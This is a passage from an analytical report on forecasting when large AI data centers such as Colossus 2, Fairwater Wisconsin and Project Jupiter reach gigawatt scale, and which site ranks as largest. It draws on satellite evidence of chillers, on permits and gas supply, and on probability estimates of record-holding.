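These figures imply about 1.9 kW per GB200 chip and 2 kW per GB300. At 1.9 kW, 550,000 chips would need about 1,050 MW. The 350 MW of cooling in Epoch's January estimate could have cooled at most about 183,000 of them, a third of the total.

SpaceX says it brought the first cluster online in 91 days and the second in 64, but it doesn't say when either started. Epoch dates the first cluster to around October 19, 2025, so if the 64 days began immediately afterward, the second was running by late December. On that assumption, which is the most favorable to Musk, Colossus 2 had 430 MW of compute power in January, or 588 to 686 MW of facility power by Epoch's method. Epoch itself thinks only the first cluster was running on January 13.

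Musk's figure makes more sense if it included the older Colossus 1 site, which Ontiveros and colleagues put at about 300 MW. With the second cluster running, the two sites together would have had about 0.9 to 1 GW in January. But Teslarati reports that the claim was about Colossus 2, so Colossus 1's capacity shouldn't count toward it. In June, SpaceX still described xAI as the first company to deploy a gigawatt-scale training cluster, but gave about 1.0 GW as the compute power of the two sites combined.

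Musk's 1.5 GW also came late, up to seven months after April. Epoch's figure for late November is 1,246 MW of IT power, which corresponds to about 1.5 GW of facility power at a peak PUE of 1.2, or 1.7 GW at 1.4. Epoch's revised forecast of May for 1 GW was much closer, either correct or about two weeks too early.

### Checking the chiller counts against the prospectus

Epoch AI takes "compute power" to mean the power of the AI servers, and multiplies it by its usual IT overhead of 1.14:

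- after the first cluster: 210 × 1.14 ≈ 239 MW of IT power
- after the second: 430 × 1.14 ≈ 490 MW
- after the next phase: 830 × 1.14 ≈ 946 MW

These are the figures Epoch uses in its timeline, so the outcome for Colossus 2 comes largely from the company's own numbers.

Epoch may have misread "compute power", since SpaceX could have meant all of the IT power. The chip counts don't show which it meant. Abilene's chips draw about 1.8 kW each for servers alone and about 2.0 kW with the other IT equipment. At those rates, 110,000 chips would draw 197 MW or 225 MW, and SpaceX's figure of 210 MW is almost exactly halfway between the two.

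The distinction could change the answer if the PUE is low. If the 830 MW is IT power, Colossus 2 had 996 MW of facility power in June at a peak PUE of 1.2, or 1,162 MW at 1.4. Epoch's default for xAI is 1.4, and SpaceX put the next phase at "over" 400 MW, so the site had probably passed 1 GW on this reading too, provided that phase was finished.

Epoch is confident that the phase was finished by June 15 because of its estimates of the equipment on site. It calculated that the cooling could support about 850 MW of IT power and the gas turbines about 900 MW. Both are below the 946 MW of IT power it lists, but even 850 MW would mean 1,020 MW of facility power at a peak PUE of 1.2.

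SpaceX's combined total of 1.0 GW gives a rough check on the timing. Subtracting about 300 MW for Colossus 1 leaves about 700 MW for Colossus 2, so about 270 MW of the next phase was already running around the start of June. Under Epoch's method, 700 MW corresponds to about 0.96 to 1.12 GW of facility power. SpaceX and Epoch may define power differently, but the result suggests that Colossus 2 crossed 1 GW in late May or June.

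More than eight months before the June prospectus, Ontiveros and colleagues used chiller counts to estimate 200 MW of cooling and 110,000 chips, close to the prospectus figures of 210 MW and about the same number of chips. The power estimate is less accurate if "compute power" means servers alone. IT power would then be 239 MW, and with a cooling overhead of 1.1, the site would have needed about 263 MW of cooling. The 200 MW estimate is 24% below that, though xAI may have added chillers between the September image and the cluster's start in October.

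The matching chip count is weaker evidence for the method. SemiAnalysis was following Musk's posts about the site, including one that showed racks already installed in July, and may have learned the planned number of chips from the company. But it counted the chillers from images, so the cooling estimate is a better test of what outsiders can work out for themselves.

### Forecasts that came closer

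Epoch AI's forecast that the first phase of Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin would open in March 2026 was nearly right. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* dates the opening to April 16, about two weeks late, based on a post by Microsoft. If the milestone is full operation, which Microsoft announced in June, the first phase was 12 weeks late.

The first phase was easier to forecast than the gigawatt sites. Its cooling equipment and backup generators already looked complete from above on September 26, 2025, so Epoch only had to estimate how long the remaining work on one building would take. The gigawatt sites had to add several buildings or large clusters of chips to reach 1 GW, and a delay to any of these additions could postpone the date.

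Epoch also forecast that Colossus 2 would have 1.4 million H100-equivalents in 2026. By late November, it estimated that the site had 1.475 million, about 5% more. But Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, updated on November 6, still listed Colossus 2 at 946 MW of IT power. Epoch had equated that capacity with 1.11 million H100-equivalents, 21% below the forecast. xAI is unlikely to have installed another 300 MW in three and a half weeks, so much of the increase probably reflects new evidence about equipment that was already there.

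The size forecast, like the date, probably came from xAI's plans. At 5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second each, the 550,000 chips planned for the site would have the capacity of 1.39 million H100s, almost exactly what Epoch forecast. xAI built a site of about the planned size, but not on schedule.

Epoch's forecasts for finished campuses aren't due yet, but Epoch has already revised some of them. In November 2025 it expected the whole Wisconsin campus to be operating by September 2027 with the equivalent of 5 million H100s. By July 2026 it expected 4.5 million in May 2028, after Microsoft replaced part of the original layout with a new design for nine buildings. Meta's Hyperion campus also had a forecast of 5 million, but around June 2026 Epoch projected 3.7 million at the start of 2028.

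## Why do sites that are visibly being built still open late?

Developers can put up the shell of a data center much faster than they can get it working. Most delays at busy sites come from fitting out and testing the building afterward, or from problems away from it, such as a missing permit or gas pipeline. These delays usually had some public warning, though not always in the satellite images.

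### Slow fit-out in New Jersey

DataOne, the developer of Nebius's campus in Vineland, New Jersey, set three targets in March 2025. Knuhtsen and colleagues used images and company statements to estimate when it met the first two:

| Capacity | Target | Estimated delivery |
|---|---|---|
| 25 MW | July 2025 | October 2025 |
| 50 MW | September 2025 | January or February 2026 |
| 100 MW | End of 2025 | Not by mid-July 2026 |

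Epoch AI's *Microsoft-Nebius New Jersey* still put the site at 50 MW of IT power in its last entry, dated July 12, 2026. More chillers had arrived by then, but they didn't look connected.

DataOne used precast and prefabricated parts to save time, and the shell went up very quickly. But some suppliers delivered late, and installing the mechanical and electrical systems took far longer than building the shell.

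The chiller installation was early evidence of the delay. In September 2025, a DataOne executive was still saying that the whole 50 MW building was about to be delivered, but images showed only enough chillers going onto the roof for 25 MW. On December 15, two weeks before 100 MW was due, crews were still installing the second batch of chillers.

Chillers only set an upper limit, however, and it isn't clear that the building had enough electricity to reach it. Epoch based its 50 MW on about 30 chillers visible in April 2026 and on DataOne's description of the first phase. But SynMax had found no heat coming from the building in March. According to Cleanview's *Nebius Vineland*, the local utility was to supply only about 5 MW, and none of the gas engines planned for the site were visible in January. Floodlight's *One of East Coast's largest data centers accused of 'violating federal law'*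 describes unpermitted generators at the site, which may have supplied some of the rest. An analyst who also looked for a power source would have had good reason to doubt the 50 MW figure.

Nebius says it has delivered every installment of capacity to Microsoft on time. Cleanview dates the first two to November 2025 and February 2026. Nebius signed its contract with Microsoft in September 2025, after DataOne had admitted a delay, so the contract dates were probably later than the ones DataOne announced in March. The contract also seems to let Nebius offer substitute capacity if it misses a date, so an on-time delivery doesn't necessarily mean that Vineland was ready.

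The time between installing chillers and starting operation varies a lot. At Vineland, Knuhtsen and colleagues think the first 25 MW was ready about a month after its chillers started going onto the roof. At Microsoft's first Fairwater building in Wisconsin, the cooling equipment looked complete to Epoch AI on September 26, 2025, but the building didn't open until 202 days later. Missing chillers are therefore strong evidence that a building won't open soon, but finished chillers are much weaker evidence that it will.

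### Missing chillers at Denton

Several problems delayed the data centers that Core Scientific was building for CoreWeave. In late 2024 the company planned to begin deliveries by the middle of 2025, including at its campus in Denton, Texas. A quarter later it promised 250 MW by the end of 2025, and reported permitting problems and a redesign prompted by changes to Nvidia's GB200 systems. By mid-2025 it was also blaming weather and construction. Knuhtsen and colleagues suspect that a transformer explosion added to the delays.

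Most of these causes are hard to see in satellite images, but their effect was visible at Denton. On October 29, 2025, nine weeks before the deadline, several buildings there had no chillers. SemiAnalysis warned its clients of delays before CoreWeave reported its third-quarter results.

Judging by Vineland, nine weeks might have been enough for one small building but was unlikely to be enough for several. The image couldn't show how late the campus would be, because the missing chillers might have been a week or six months away. An analyst also needed to know how much of the 250 MW target depended on Denton, because the target covered all of Core Scientific's sites for CoreWeave.

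Electrical equipment can cause longer waits. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that most critical items take more than a year to arrive, and that suppliers quote three to five years for one transformer component. If a developer ordered that component on the day land clearing began, it would arrive at least 15 months after SynMax's median opening date. Buyers avoid this delay by paying early to reserve a place in the queue, but outsiders rarely see these reservations. They may see that a substation is unfinished, but even a complete one can have faults. The Information mentions a transformer from China that had to be rebuilt.

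### Permits and gas in New Mexico

Project Jupiter is a campus that STACK Infrastructure and its partner are building for Oracle and OpenAI in Doña Ana County, New Mexico. In October 2026, crews were working near the cooling equipment, but nobody had started building the power plant. Gentin (2026) reports in *Oracle touts Project Jupiter benefits during tour as wrangling over power continues* that the developers were waiting for an air-quality permit.

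Project Jupiter's campus has no public plan for a grid connection, so its own power plant has to supply all of its electricity. The first design for the plant used gas turbines. Under federal rules, a plant that could emit 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year needs a much longer review. *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Ontiveros, 2026) calculates that a gas plant running all year would reach that limit at about 259 MW, assuming a plausible emission rate. The latest design is for 2,450 MW.

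The developers split the plant in two and asked for limits of 248.90 tons on one half and 249.97 on the other. In December 2025, state regulators replied that the halves could emit up to 521 and 388 tons, and that limits so close to the threshold weren't enforceable. The developers lowered both to 245 tons. In March, after about 7,155 public comments, the state extended its review by three months and ordered a hearing. On April 27, 2026 the developers withdrew both applications and switched to fuel cells, which generate electricity from gas without burning it. Expected emissions fell to about 37 tons, but the permit process had to start again.

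Fuel cells still need gas, and the pipeline was running late too. Transwestern, the pipeline company, had agreed to start service on August 15, 2026, but did not apply for federal approval until January 29, less than seven months before that date. A shorter pipeline, for the Louisiana power plants that will serve Meta's Hyperion campus, is scheduled to take 19 months from application to service. If Transwestern's pipeline took as long, gas would reach New Mexico in late August 2027.

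In March, New Mexico's land office refused to let the pipeline cross state land. In April, staff at the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) protested the application, and in May the agency opened a full review. Oracle nevertheless told investors on June 10 to expect the first deliveries in the first half of 2027. Knuhtsen and colleagues answered eight days later with a forecast of 2029. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* (2026) has a date in between, but these forecasts are for different milestones:

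| Forecaster | Date of forecast or update | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | June 10, 2026 | First deliveries to the customer | First half of 2027 |
| SemiAnalysis | June 18, 2026 | First power | 2029 |
| Epoch AI | July 31, 2026 | Whole campus complete | December 31, 2028 |
| SemiAnalysis | September 10, 2026 | First gas | April or May 2027 |
| SemiAnalysis | September 10, 2026 | All 2.45 GW of on-site power | Mid-2028 |

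Oracle and Epoch could both be right, since Oracle's date is for the first deliveries and Epoch's is for the last. A stormwater permit gives December 2027 as the end of construction, and Epoch added a year to be conservative. Epoch doesn't mention the pipeline or the air permit as reasons.

SemiAnalysis's June forecast contradicted Oracle's, but the firm has since moved much closer to Oracle. If gas arrives by May 2027, the site could get its first power at least a year and a half earlier than SemiAnalysis expected in June. SemiAnalysis cites the stability of its national totals as a sign of quality, but it made this very large revision to one site's forecast in under three months.

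Oracle's date is still possible, but the schedule is tight. In August, Transwestern delayed the pipeline's start of service to February 1, 2027, while Oracle maintained that the project "remains on schedule", according to KANW's *Proposed gas pipeline for Project Jupiter data center delayed to 2027* (2026). Holbrook and colleagues doubt the February date because FERC had approved none of 33 comparable pipelines before the public comment period closed. They estimate that Oracle would have one to three months after the first gas arrives to start the fuel cells and hand over working computers.

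The state supreme court also paused Project Jupiter's air permit process in August, then unanimously let it resume in September (Salas, 2026, *NM Supreme Court lifts stay on Project Jupiter permit*). The regulator's deadline was November 23. At the end of October, neither the state environment department nor the hearing officer would officially decide on the timeline, which Searchlight New Mexico's *Tensions increase over tight timeline for Project Jupiter's air quality permit* (2026) calls unrealistic.

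The buildings are less of an obstacle. Epoch usually allows 150 days between a finished roof and opening, so a building needs its roof finished by the end of January 2027 to open by June 30.

Much of the evidence that the site might open late was public before Oracle gave its date in June. In February, a notice in the Federal Register (2026) described the pipeline application. In April, KANW's *Federal regulatory staff protest proposed New Mexico pipeline for data center* (2026) reported that the protest would probably delay construction. One of the original air-permit applications listed turbine models "depending on availability for purchase", so the developers evidently hadn't secured them. Satellite images were less informative. In June, Epoch saw structural work on the main buildings and two cleared areas that were probably for the power plant. This showed that the plant was less far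 along than the buildings, but not that it had no permit or fuel.

### Power plants on site

OpenAI's partners are building 6.8 GW of their own generation at Stargate sites to avoid waiting years for a grid connection, according to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*. Cleanview argues that this hasn't worked as planned, noting that Amazon's grid-powered campus at New Carlisle reached 1 GW before the Stargate site at Abilene did. It also cites reporting that problems with power and cooling equipment took Abilene offline for days at a time during its first winter.

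Cleanview's main example of a delay is Abilene's third and fourth buildings, but Cleanview doesn't show that on-site power caused the delay, and Abilene also has substations for 1.2 GW. Colossus 2 is a counterexample, since it relies on gas turbines and still reached 1 GW unusually fast.

A better explanation for the differences between sites is how long permits take in each state. Holbrook and colleagues give several examples:

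- **Texas** authorized a 560 MW fuel-cell plant 26 days after receiving the application, for a $900 fee.
- **Mississippi** let xAI run turbines for Colossus 2 for up to 12 months without an air permit by treating them as temporary. The data center is in Tennessee, but xAI put the power plant just across the state line.
- **New Mexico** received the first applications for Project Jupiter in November 2025, and the developers still had no permit eleven months later.

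Permitting has been slow in New Jersey too. DataOne planned 400 MW of gas engines at Vineland, but its application stalled over whether to count the site and a neighboring glass factory as a single source of pollution. In May 2026, Nebius announced a switch to fuel cells, with operation expected later that year. The city has since ordered DataOne to stop work on the fuel cells and a gas tank, alleging that the company started without approval, according to WHYY's *City of Vineland, N.J. issues stop-work order to parts of data center*.

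Two of the first things to check at a site with its own power plant are therefore which US state it is in and the status of its air permit. A missing permit is more informative than a granted one. Holbrook and colleagues point out that a developer can get a standard permit in Texas without a tenant, financing, equipment or gas.

A finished power plant can still have trouble running AI chips, because their power demand changes quickly. At xAI's first Colossus site, demand jumped by 10 to 20 MW several times a second, which stressed the turbines. xAI added 150 MW of batteries to smooth it out. Holbrook and colleagues estimate that Project Jupiter's fuel cells will need about 1.6 GW of supercapacitors (devices that store and release electricity quickly), while the largest existing installation is 58 MW. If a plant has generators but no visible storage beside them, an analyst should ask how the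 operator will handle these swings.

### A redesign in Wisconsin

Some dates slip because the owner changes the design during construction. In September 2025, Epoch AI saw a foundation and a substation under way for a third building at Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin. By May 15, 2026, crews had replaced the grading for the original design with grading for nine new buildings. The redesign pushed Epoch's date for the whole campus back about eight months, to May 2028.

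Epoch expects each new building to have about 170 MW of IT power, compared with 369 MW in the first. It also assumes that the new buildings will hold much newer chips, with about 2,400 H100-equivalents per megawatt instead of 1,200, so its forecast of the campus's computing capacity fell only about 10%. If Microsoft installed chips only as efficient as those in the first building, the same IT power would give about 2.7 million H100-equivalents instead of 4.5 million.

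The May 2028 date is only a rough guide because Epoch allowed two years from the new grading and gave all nine buildings the same date. Some of the buildings will probably open earlier.

The regrading was the warning sign. Epoch's sharp images of the site are from September, January and May, but an analyst could have used free satellite images to date the regrading more closely. An analyst who checked only the most advanced buildings would have missed it, because the first one opened in April and the second was still going up.

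A change of customer may leave no visible sign. OpenAI dropped a planned expansion at Abilene in March 2026, and Crusoe later signed Microsoft instead, according to Cleanview. Forecasts of OpenAI's capacity that included the expansion would have been too high, even if the buildings opened on time.

### Schedules that were too short from the start

Atif Ansar, a co-founder of the scheduling-software company Foresight, says that nine in ten data centers are late, by 34% on average. At that rate, a two-year project takes about two years and eight months. In Fierce Network's *Optimism could kill the data center boom*, he blames poor estimation more than power or supply chains, because developers already know how long those take.

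Ansar sells software that addresses this problem, and the article doesn't explain how he got the figures. His 90% late rate is also far above the 28–50% for projects due within about a year, perhaps partly because it uses the original schedules.

His explanation fits some of these cases. Late suppliers accounted for only about two months of the delay to DataOne's first 50 MW, and the company had never built a data center in the United States. In New Mexico, the immediate obstacles were permits and a pipeline, but the schedule allowed less than seven months to approve and build the pipeline, which was too short even without local opposition.

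This kind of error is the easiest to catch early, because even before construction starts, an analyst can compare the promised schedule with those of completed projects. Knuhtsen and colleagues note that a data center can take more than four years from land purchase to delivery. They treat an unknown developer's promise to open within a year as a warning sign, especially if the developer is still looking for a customer.

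### Sites that opened sooner than past builds suggested

Adding a standard delay to every date would have made some forecasts too late. Crusoe began vertical construction on Abilene's first two buildings in September 2024 and announced 12 months later that they were operational, the fastest build that Cleanview has measured. A forecast based on SynMax's older benchmark, which is about five months longer than its current one, would have been March or April 2026. Epoch gives a later date for the second building, December 2025, but the forecast would still have been about three months too late.

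Averages are even less useful for the largest sites. In November 2025, Epoch AI found that the sites it tracked took, or were projected to take, between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach 1 GW. A forecast based on the middle of that range, 2.3 years, would have had Colossus 2 reaching 1 GW in June 2027, a year too late.

Cleanview's *Stargate Project Jupiter* reports that thousands of people worked around the clock at Abilene, where Crusoe finished the first building shell six months after land clearing began. At the New Mexico site, no vertical construction was visible after seven months, and Cleanview concludes that the first buildings there are unlikely to open before mid-2027.

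The shell at Vineland also went up quickly, but that site was late. Abilene had a much better power supply, since it had a grid connection and Texas had approved Crusoe's gas plant six days after the application. A quickly built shell is a good reason to move a forecast earlier only if the power and cooling are keeping up.

A fast first phase also does not mean that the next one will be as fast. The first two buildings at Abilene took 12 months. The third and fourth had already taken about 15 by June 2026, although the same company was building the same design on the same site.

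## Why do claims about the first or largest data center go out of date?

A forecaster can predict a site's size and opening date correctly and still get its rank wrong, because another site, perhaps one the forecaster doesn't know about, may open sooner or be larger. Even a correct claim about rank may not stay true for long. In a list of record-holders that Epoch AI published in June 2026, the typical site had held the record for about two months.

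### The odds that the favorite comes first

Suppose an analyst expects one site to reach 1 GW a month before another. Each date has an error with a standard deviation of three months, so it will be within three months of the truth about two-thirds of the time. If the two errors are independent, the standard deviation of the gap between the dates is:

- √(3² + 3²) ≈ 4.2 months

A one-month lead is small compared with that. If the errors follow a bell curve, the site with the earlier forecast date comes first only about 59% of the time. With a five-month lead, it comes first about 88% of the time.

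Epoch AI expects its dates for record-holding sites to be correct to within three months 80% of the time, which implies a standard deviation of about 2.3 months. That margin applies to sites that have already opened, so forecasts should be less certain.

Additional competing sites lower the odds further. The table applies the three-month error to the five sites that Epoch expected to reach 1 GW in 2026.

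| Site | Forecast month | Chance of being first |
|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | January | 44% |
| Colossus 2 | February | 29% |
| Fayetteville | March | 18% |
| Prometheus | May | 6% |
| Abilene | July | 2% |

New Carlisle was the site most likely to reach 1 GW first, but its chance of doing so was below 50%. By Epoch's later estimates, it did come first, in March, ahead of Colossus 2 in May or June. Epoch's pick was therefore better than that of Ontiveros and colleagues, who in 2025 had described Colossus 2 as on track to be the world's first gigawatt-scale AI data center. This result isn't certain, because Epoch's margin of error leaves a sizable chance that New Carlisle was still below 1 GW in March.

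Epoch predicted the order of the first two sites correctly, although both were late. A delay that affects every site leaves the order unchanged. If the forecast errors have a correlation of 0.5 instead of being independent, the chance that the site with the earlier forecast date comes first rises from 59% to 63% with a one-month lead, and from 88% to 95% with a five-month lead. A forecaster can therefore be somewhat more confident about the order than a calculation that assumes independent errors suggests, provided that the likely causes of delay are shared, such as a chip shortage that would probably hit most sites, rather than limited to one site, such as a missing air permit.

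When two forecast dates are very close, either site is almost equally likely to be first. In June 2026, Epoch expected New Carlisle to take the record for computing capacity on June 21, less than two weeks away, and Colossus 2 to pass it on July 1. With a gap of ten days, the same arithmetic gives New Carlisle a 53% chance of reaching its milestone first. Epoch now dates the Colossus 2 expansion to June 15 and the New Carlisle expansion to October 19, so New Carlisle did not hold the record during those ten days.

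### Record-holders since 2024

Epoch's June list ranks sites by computing capacity. The last column gives the time until another site took over.

| Record-holder | Took the record | H100-equivalents at the time | Days held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Papillion | August 11, 2024 | 80,000 | At least 22 |
| Colossus 1 | September 2, 2024 | 100,000 | 294 |
| New Carlisle | June 23, 2025 | 300,000 | 113 |
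| Fayetteville | October 14, 2025 | 370,000 | 70 |
| New Carlisle | December 23, 2025 | 470,000 | 66 |
| Prometheus | February 27, 2026 | 490,000 | 24 |
| New Carlisle | March 23, 2026 | 690,000 | 66 |
| Prometheus | May 28, 2026 | 760,000 | Current when published |

The lead changed seven times in less than 22 months, and the median time in first place was 66 days. That is shorter than the three-month margin of error on Epoch's dates, so some of these changes may have happened in a different order or not at all.

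The size estimates are also uncertain. Prometheus took the record in February, when its estimated size was only about 4% above New Carlisle's. Epoch expects each estimate for a record-holder to be within a factor of 1.3 of the true size 80% of the time. If the errors in the two estimates are independent, there was about a 56% chance that Prometheus was actually larger.

Epoch later decided that it wasn't, and its October revision removed both periods in which Prometheus had held the record. In the revised data, New Carlisle holds the record continuously from December 23 to June 14, when two more buildings at Fayetteville made that campus larger. Colossus 2 passed them both the next day. By these dates, Fayetteville was the world's largest AI data center for one day, but the dates aren't precise enough to show whether this happened.

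Colossus 2 has held the record for computing capacity ever since, which by early December was nearly six months. Only Colossus 1 has clearly held it longer without interruption. New Carlisle's run, after correction, was about as long as Colossus 2's and may have been a few days longer.

Claims about the largest data center go out of date quickly because the record size grows so fast. Epoch found that it had doubled every seven months, with a plausible range for annual growth of 2.3 to 5.1 times. On that trend, a record-holder that stopped expanding would be half the size of the largest site seven months later.

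### Largest by which measure?

The order depends on what the analyst measures. These are the top five in Epoch's figures from November 2026:

| Rank | IT power now | H100-equivalents now | Planned IT power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Colossus 2: 1,246 MW | Colossus 2: 1,475,000 | Fairwater Wisconsin: 2,263 MW |
| 2 | New Carlisle: 1,037 MW | Abilene: 1,019,000 | New Carlisle: 1,925 MW |
| 3 | Abilene: 824 MW | New Carlisle: 818,000 | Stargate New Mexico: 1,750 MW |
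| 4 | Prometheus: 676 MW | Prometheus: 770,000 | Hyperion: 1,632 MW |
| 5 | Fayetteville: 636 MW | Fayetteville: 769,000 | Colossus 2: 1,531 MW |

Colossus 2 is first today by either measure, but fifth by planned size. Two of the sites in the last column have no computing capacity yet. Prometheus and Fayetteville are practically tied by computing capacity, since the difference of 1,000 H100-equivalents is much smaller than the error in either estimate.

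The date a site took the lead can also depend on the measure. Colossus 1 passed Google's Papillion site in computing capacity in September 2024, but Epoch AI has Papillion ahead in IT power until February 17, 2025, more than five months later.

In November 2026, the leader briefly differed between the two measures. Colossus 2 had led by IT power since June, with 946 MW to New Carlisle's 910 MW. New Carlisle passed it on October 19, and Colossus 2 regained the lead in late November. On November 6, Epoch updated its power ranking, with New Carlisle in first place. The same day, it published a report on a Huawei site, and the report's summary on its website calls Colossus 2 the world's largest AI data center. Both statements fit Epoch's figures, because the report compared computing capacity.

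The sites' actual ranking by power may not have changed that autumn. New Carlisle's October increase was based on an estimated opening date, and much of Colossus 2's November increase probably came from new evidence about equipment already on site. Given Epoch's margin of error for IT power, there was only about a 60% chance that New Carlisle was the larger site on November 6, and there is about a 69% chance that Colossus 2 is larger now. The chance that Colossus 2 leads Abilene in computing capacity is higher, at roughly 84–90%.

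Epoch's November 2025 forecast that Colossus 2 would be the most powerful data center of 2026 has held up well. Colossus 2 has ranked first in computing capacity since June, and in IT power for all but five or six weeks of that time.

Old rankings can also remain on a forecaster's own website. A general summary of Epoch AI's work names New Carlisle as the largest known AI data center, with computing power equal to roughly 700,000 H100s. That figure matches Epoch's estimate for the site between March and October 2026, but Colossus 2 had passed New Carlisle by June.

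SemiAnalysis and Epoch ranked the same sites differently in early 2026. SemiAnalysis groups campuses that a company can link to train one model, while Epoch treats most of them as separate data centers. According to Data Center Richness, SemiAnalysis put Google's cluster around Omaha and Council Bluffs first, Google's Columbus cluster second and New Carlisle fourth. Epoch had New Carlisle reaching 1 GW first.

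Grouping explains only part of the disagreement. In Epoch's June data, Google's Omaha, Papillion and Council Bluffs sites together had about 237,000 H100-equivalents in January, about half of New Carlisle's 470,000. SemiAnalysis must have counted other buildings at Google's sites or estimated far more equipment in the same ones. Both of Google's clusters also run ordinary cloud services, and Epoch mostly leaves out data centers that opened before 2024.

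Columbus is a clearer case because it is larger than New Carlisle only if cloud computing counts. SemiAnalysis puts Columbus at a gigawatt, but only about 500 MW of that serves AI. Epoch put New Carlisle at 626 MW of IT power at the time.

Claims about the largest data center can refer to who owns the chips or who uses them. SpaceXAI owns the chips at Colossus 2, but in August Epoch AI listed three users: SpaceXAI, Anthropic and Cursor, a maker of coding software. Their shares aren't public. OpenAI is the only listed user at Abilene, so a company would need more than 69% of Colossus 2's computing capacity to exceed what OpenAI has at Abilene. "SpaceXAI owns the largest data center" is therefore a much safer claim than "SpaceXAI has the most computing at one site".

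The largest data center isn't necessarily the largest training cluster, because a company can divide a site among many jobs. Musk's January claim about Colossus 2 referred to a gigawatt training cluster, which is harder for outsiders to check than the size of the site.

### What an announcement should change

A company's announcement can immediately make an analyst's estimate out of date. How much a forecaster should revise the estimate depends on whether the announcement is about equipment that is running, an expansion, a change of tenant or only a plan.

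News about equipment that is already running should change a forecast the most. Oracle reported in September 2026 that it had delivered six buildings at Abilene. After checking what kind of power the figure measured, a forecaster could have immediately raised their estimate of the site's current capacity by the full amount. Epoch AI's database took seven weeks to catch up. According to its change log, Abilene rose from 509,000 to 764,000 H100-equivalents on October 28, then to 1,019,000 on November 1.

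The site's estimated capacity thus doubled in four days, moving it to second place by computing capacity. Oracle's statement supports the first increase. The second was recorded because Epoch's expected date for the last two buildings had arrived, so a forecaster should still treat it as a forecast.

An announced expansion should change the estimate of a site's future size more than the estimate of when it will reach that size. On November 29, Musk posted that a new grid connection would bring Colossus 2 almost 1 GW more power. Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026) notes that the Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal utility that would supply the power, had given no capacity or date for the connection. The utility's last documented approval was for more than 100 MW.

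A week later, Musk said the site would roughly double from 1,246 MW within about 30 days (Winer, 2026, *In ~30 days one single SpaceX data center will have more AI*). The grid connection alone wouldn't be enough, because at a peak PUE of 1.2, another 1 GW of facility power would support only about 830 MW of IT power. That would bring the total to about 2,080 MW, but doubling would take nearly 2,500 MW. Epoch's August projection was 1,531 MW in February 2027, and even that relied on mobile cooling units.

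Musk's earlier schedule seems to have slipped. In September he said Colossus 2 was running 550,000 chips and would add 220,000 that weekend, another 220,000 by the end of November and another 220,000 by the end of December, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *上线66万英伟达Blackwell GPU* (2026). That would be 990,000 chips by the end of November, or 770,000 if the 550,000 already included the weekend's batch. Epoch's late-November estimate of computing capacity implies about 584,000. Epoch's estimate may be out of date again, but a forecaster has little reason to expect the doubling by early January.

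Colossus 2 already ranks first, so the expansion would only increase its lead. The same expansion announced for New Carlisle or Abilene could change the ranking.

A change of tenant should change the forecasts for the companies involved but leave the forecast for the buildings mostly the same. OpenAI had planned to expand Abilene from 1.2 GW to 2.1 GW, then decided to put the extra capacity elsewhere. Microsoft took the adjacent 900 MW site instead, according to Epoch AI. The planned construction in Abilene stayed about the same, but a ranking by user should now count the 900 MW under Microsoft instead of OpenAI. OpenAI's total won't fall by the full 900 MW if it builds that capacity at other sites, although it may come later.

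Because of the switch, Epoch now lists the expansion as a separate data center. In June, it projected that the expansion would have 1.5 million H100-equivalents in November 2027. Together with Abilene's present 1.02 million, that would make about 2.5 million, more than Epoch's latest projections show for either Colossus 2 or the Cedar Rapids site in Iowa by then. Epoch's definition requires a shared operator but not a shared owner, so if Crusoe operates both halves, an analyst could reasonably count them as one site and get a different record-holder.

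A data center that is planned but not under construction should barely affect rankings for the next year or so. For example, SpaceX has proposed a campus in Cochise County, Arizona, and requested up to 6 GW for it. Musk named it Colossus 3 on November 27. According to Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 3 Named for 6 GW Cochise County Data Center* (2026), the state's attorney general had asked the county to delay a vote scheduled for December 9.

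Even if crews started clearing the land on the day of that vote, SynMax's typical construction time would put the first building in September 2028. If it were built as fast as Colossus 2, the site would reach 1 GW in March 2028. A forecaster could give Colossus 3 some chance of being the largest data center around 2030, but the site should not affect a forecast for 2027.

### Sites missing from the database

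All these odds leave out rivals that the forecaster hasn't found. Epoch's database covers an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing capacity (90% interval 30% to 79%). If the average tracked site has about the same computing capacity per megawatt as the top five, the 15.7 GW in the database amounts to roughly 17 million H100-equivalents. The amount missing is then:

- at 30% coverage: about 40 million
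- at 46%: about 20 million
- at 79%: about 4.5 million

Even 4.5 million would be enough for three more sites the size of Colossus 2. Many smaller sites have older chips, which would lower these totals somewhat, but the coverage figure alone can't rule out a larger site.

Epoch's search results are better evidence. Its database grew from 13 sites to 99 in about a year, and the five largest by IT power are still the five it named at the start. Its estimated coverage rose from 26% at the end of March 2026 to 46% in December, but no newly discovered site became the largest, so the missing capacity is probably spread across many smaller data centers. Epoch also looks for the largest sites first, and a campus that needs a gigawatt of power is hard to hide from local officials and utilities.

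This evidence is weaker for the sites that Epoch AI's methods are worst at finding. These include Amazon's standard buildings, which lack visible cooling fans, and sites in countries such as China, where Epoch notes that a rectangular building often covers the substation. Most of the sites Epoch tracks are in the United States. A large unknown site is more likely to be abroad or to consist of buildings that each look unremarkable.

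A forecaster can account for unknown sites by multiplying two probabilities. If a site has an 88% chance of beating its known rivals, and there is a 5% chance that an unknown site is ahead of it, its chance of being first is 0.88 × 0.95, or about 84%. The 5% is a judgment, but leaving it out means assuming the chance is zero. Epoch avoids the problem in its database by calling Colossus 2 the largest *known* AI data center.

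Comparisons between regions are more easily distorted by missing sites. Winer finds that Colossus 2 already has more capacity than all of the European Union's known AI sites combined. But a count of known sites can leave out a lot of capacity, and any omission makes the EU total too low.

### Will anything pass Colossus 2 before mid-2027?

In June 2026, Epoch forecast that no data center would have "meaningfully greater capacity" than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. It had reviewed every site it knew of that could plausibly take the record. It expected three to do so around the end of 2027:

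| Site | Expected date | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Goodnight, Texas | October 2027 | 2.0 million |
| QTS Cedar Rapids, Iowa | November 2027 | 3.5 million |
| Hyperion, Louisiana | January 2028 | 3.7 million |

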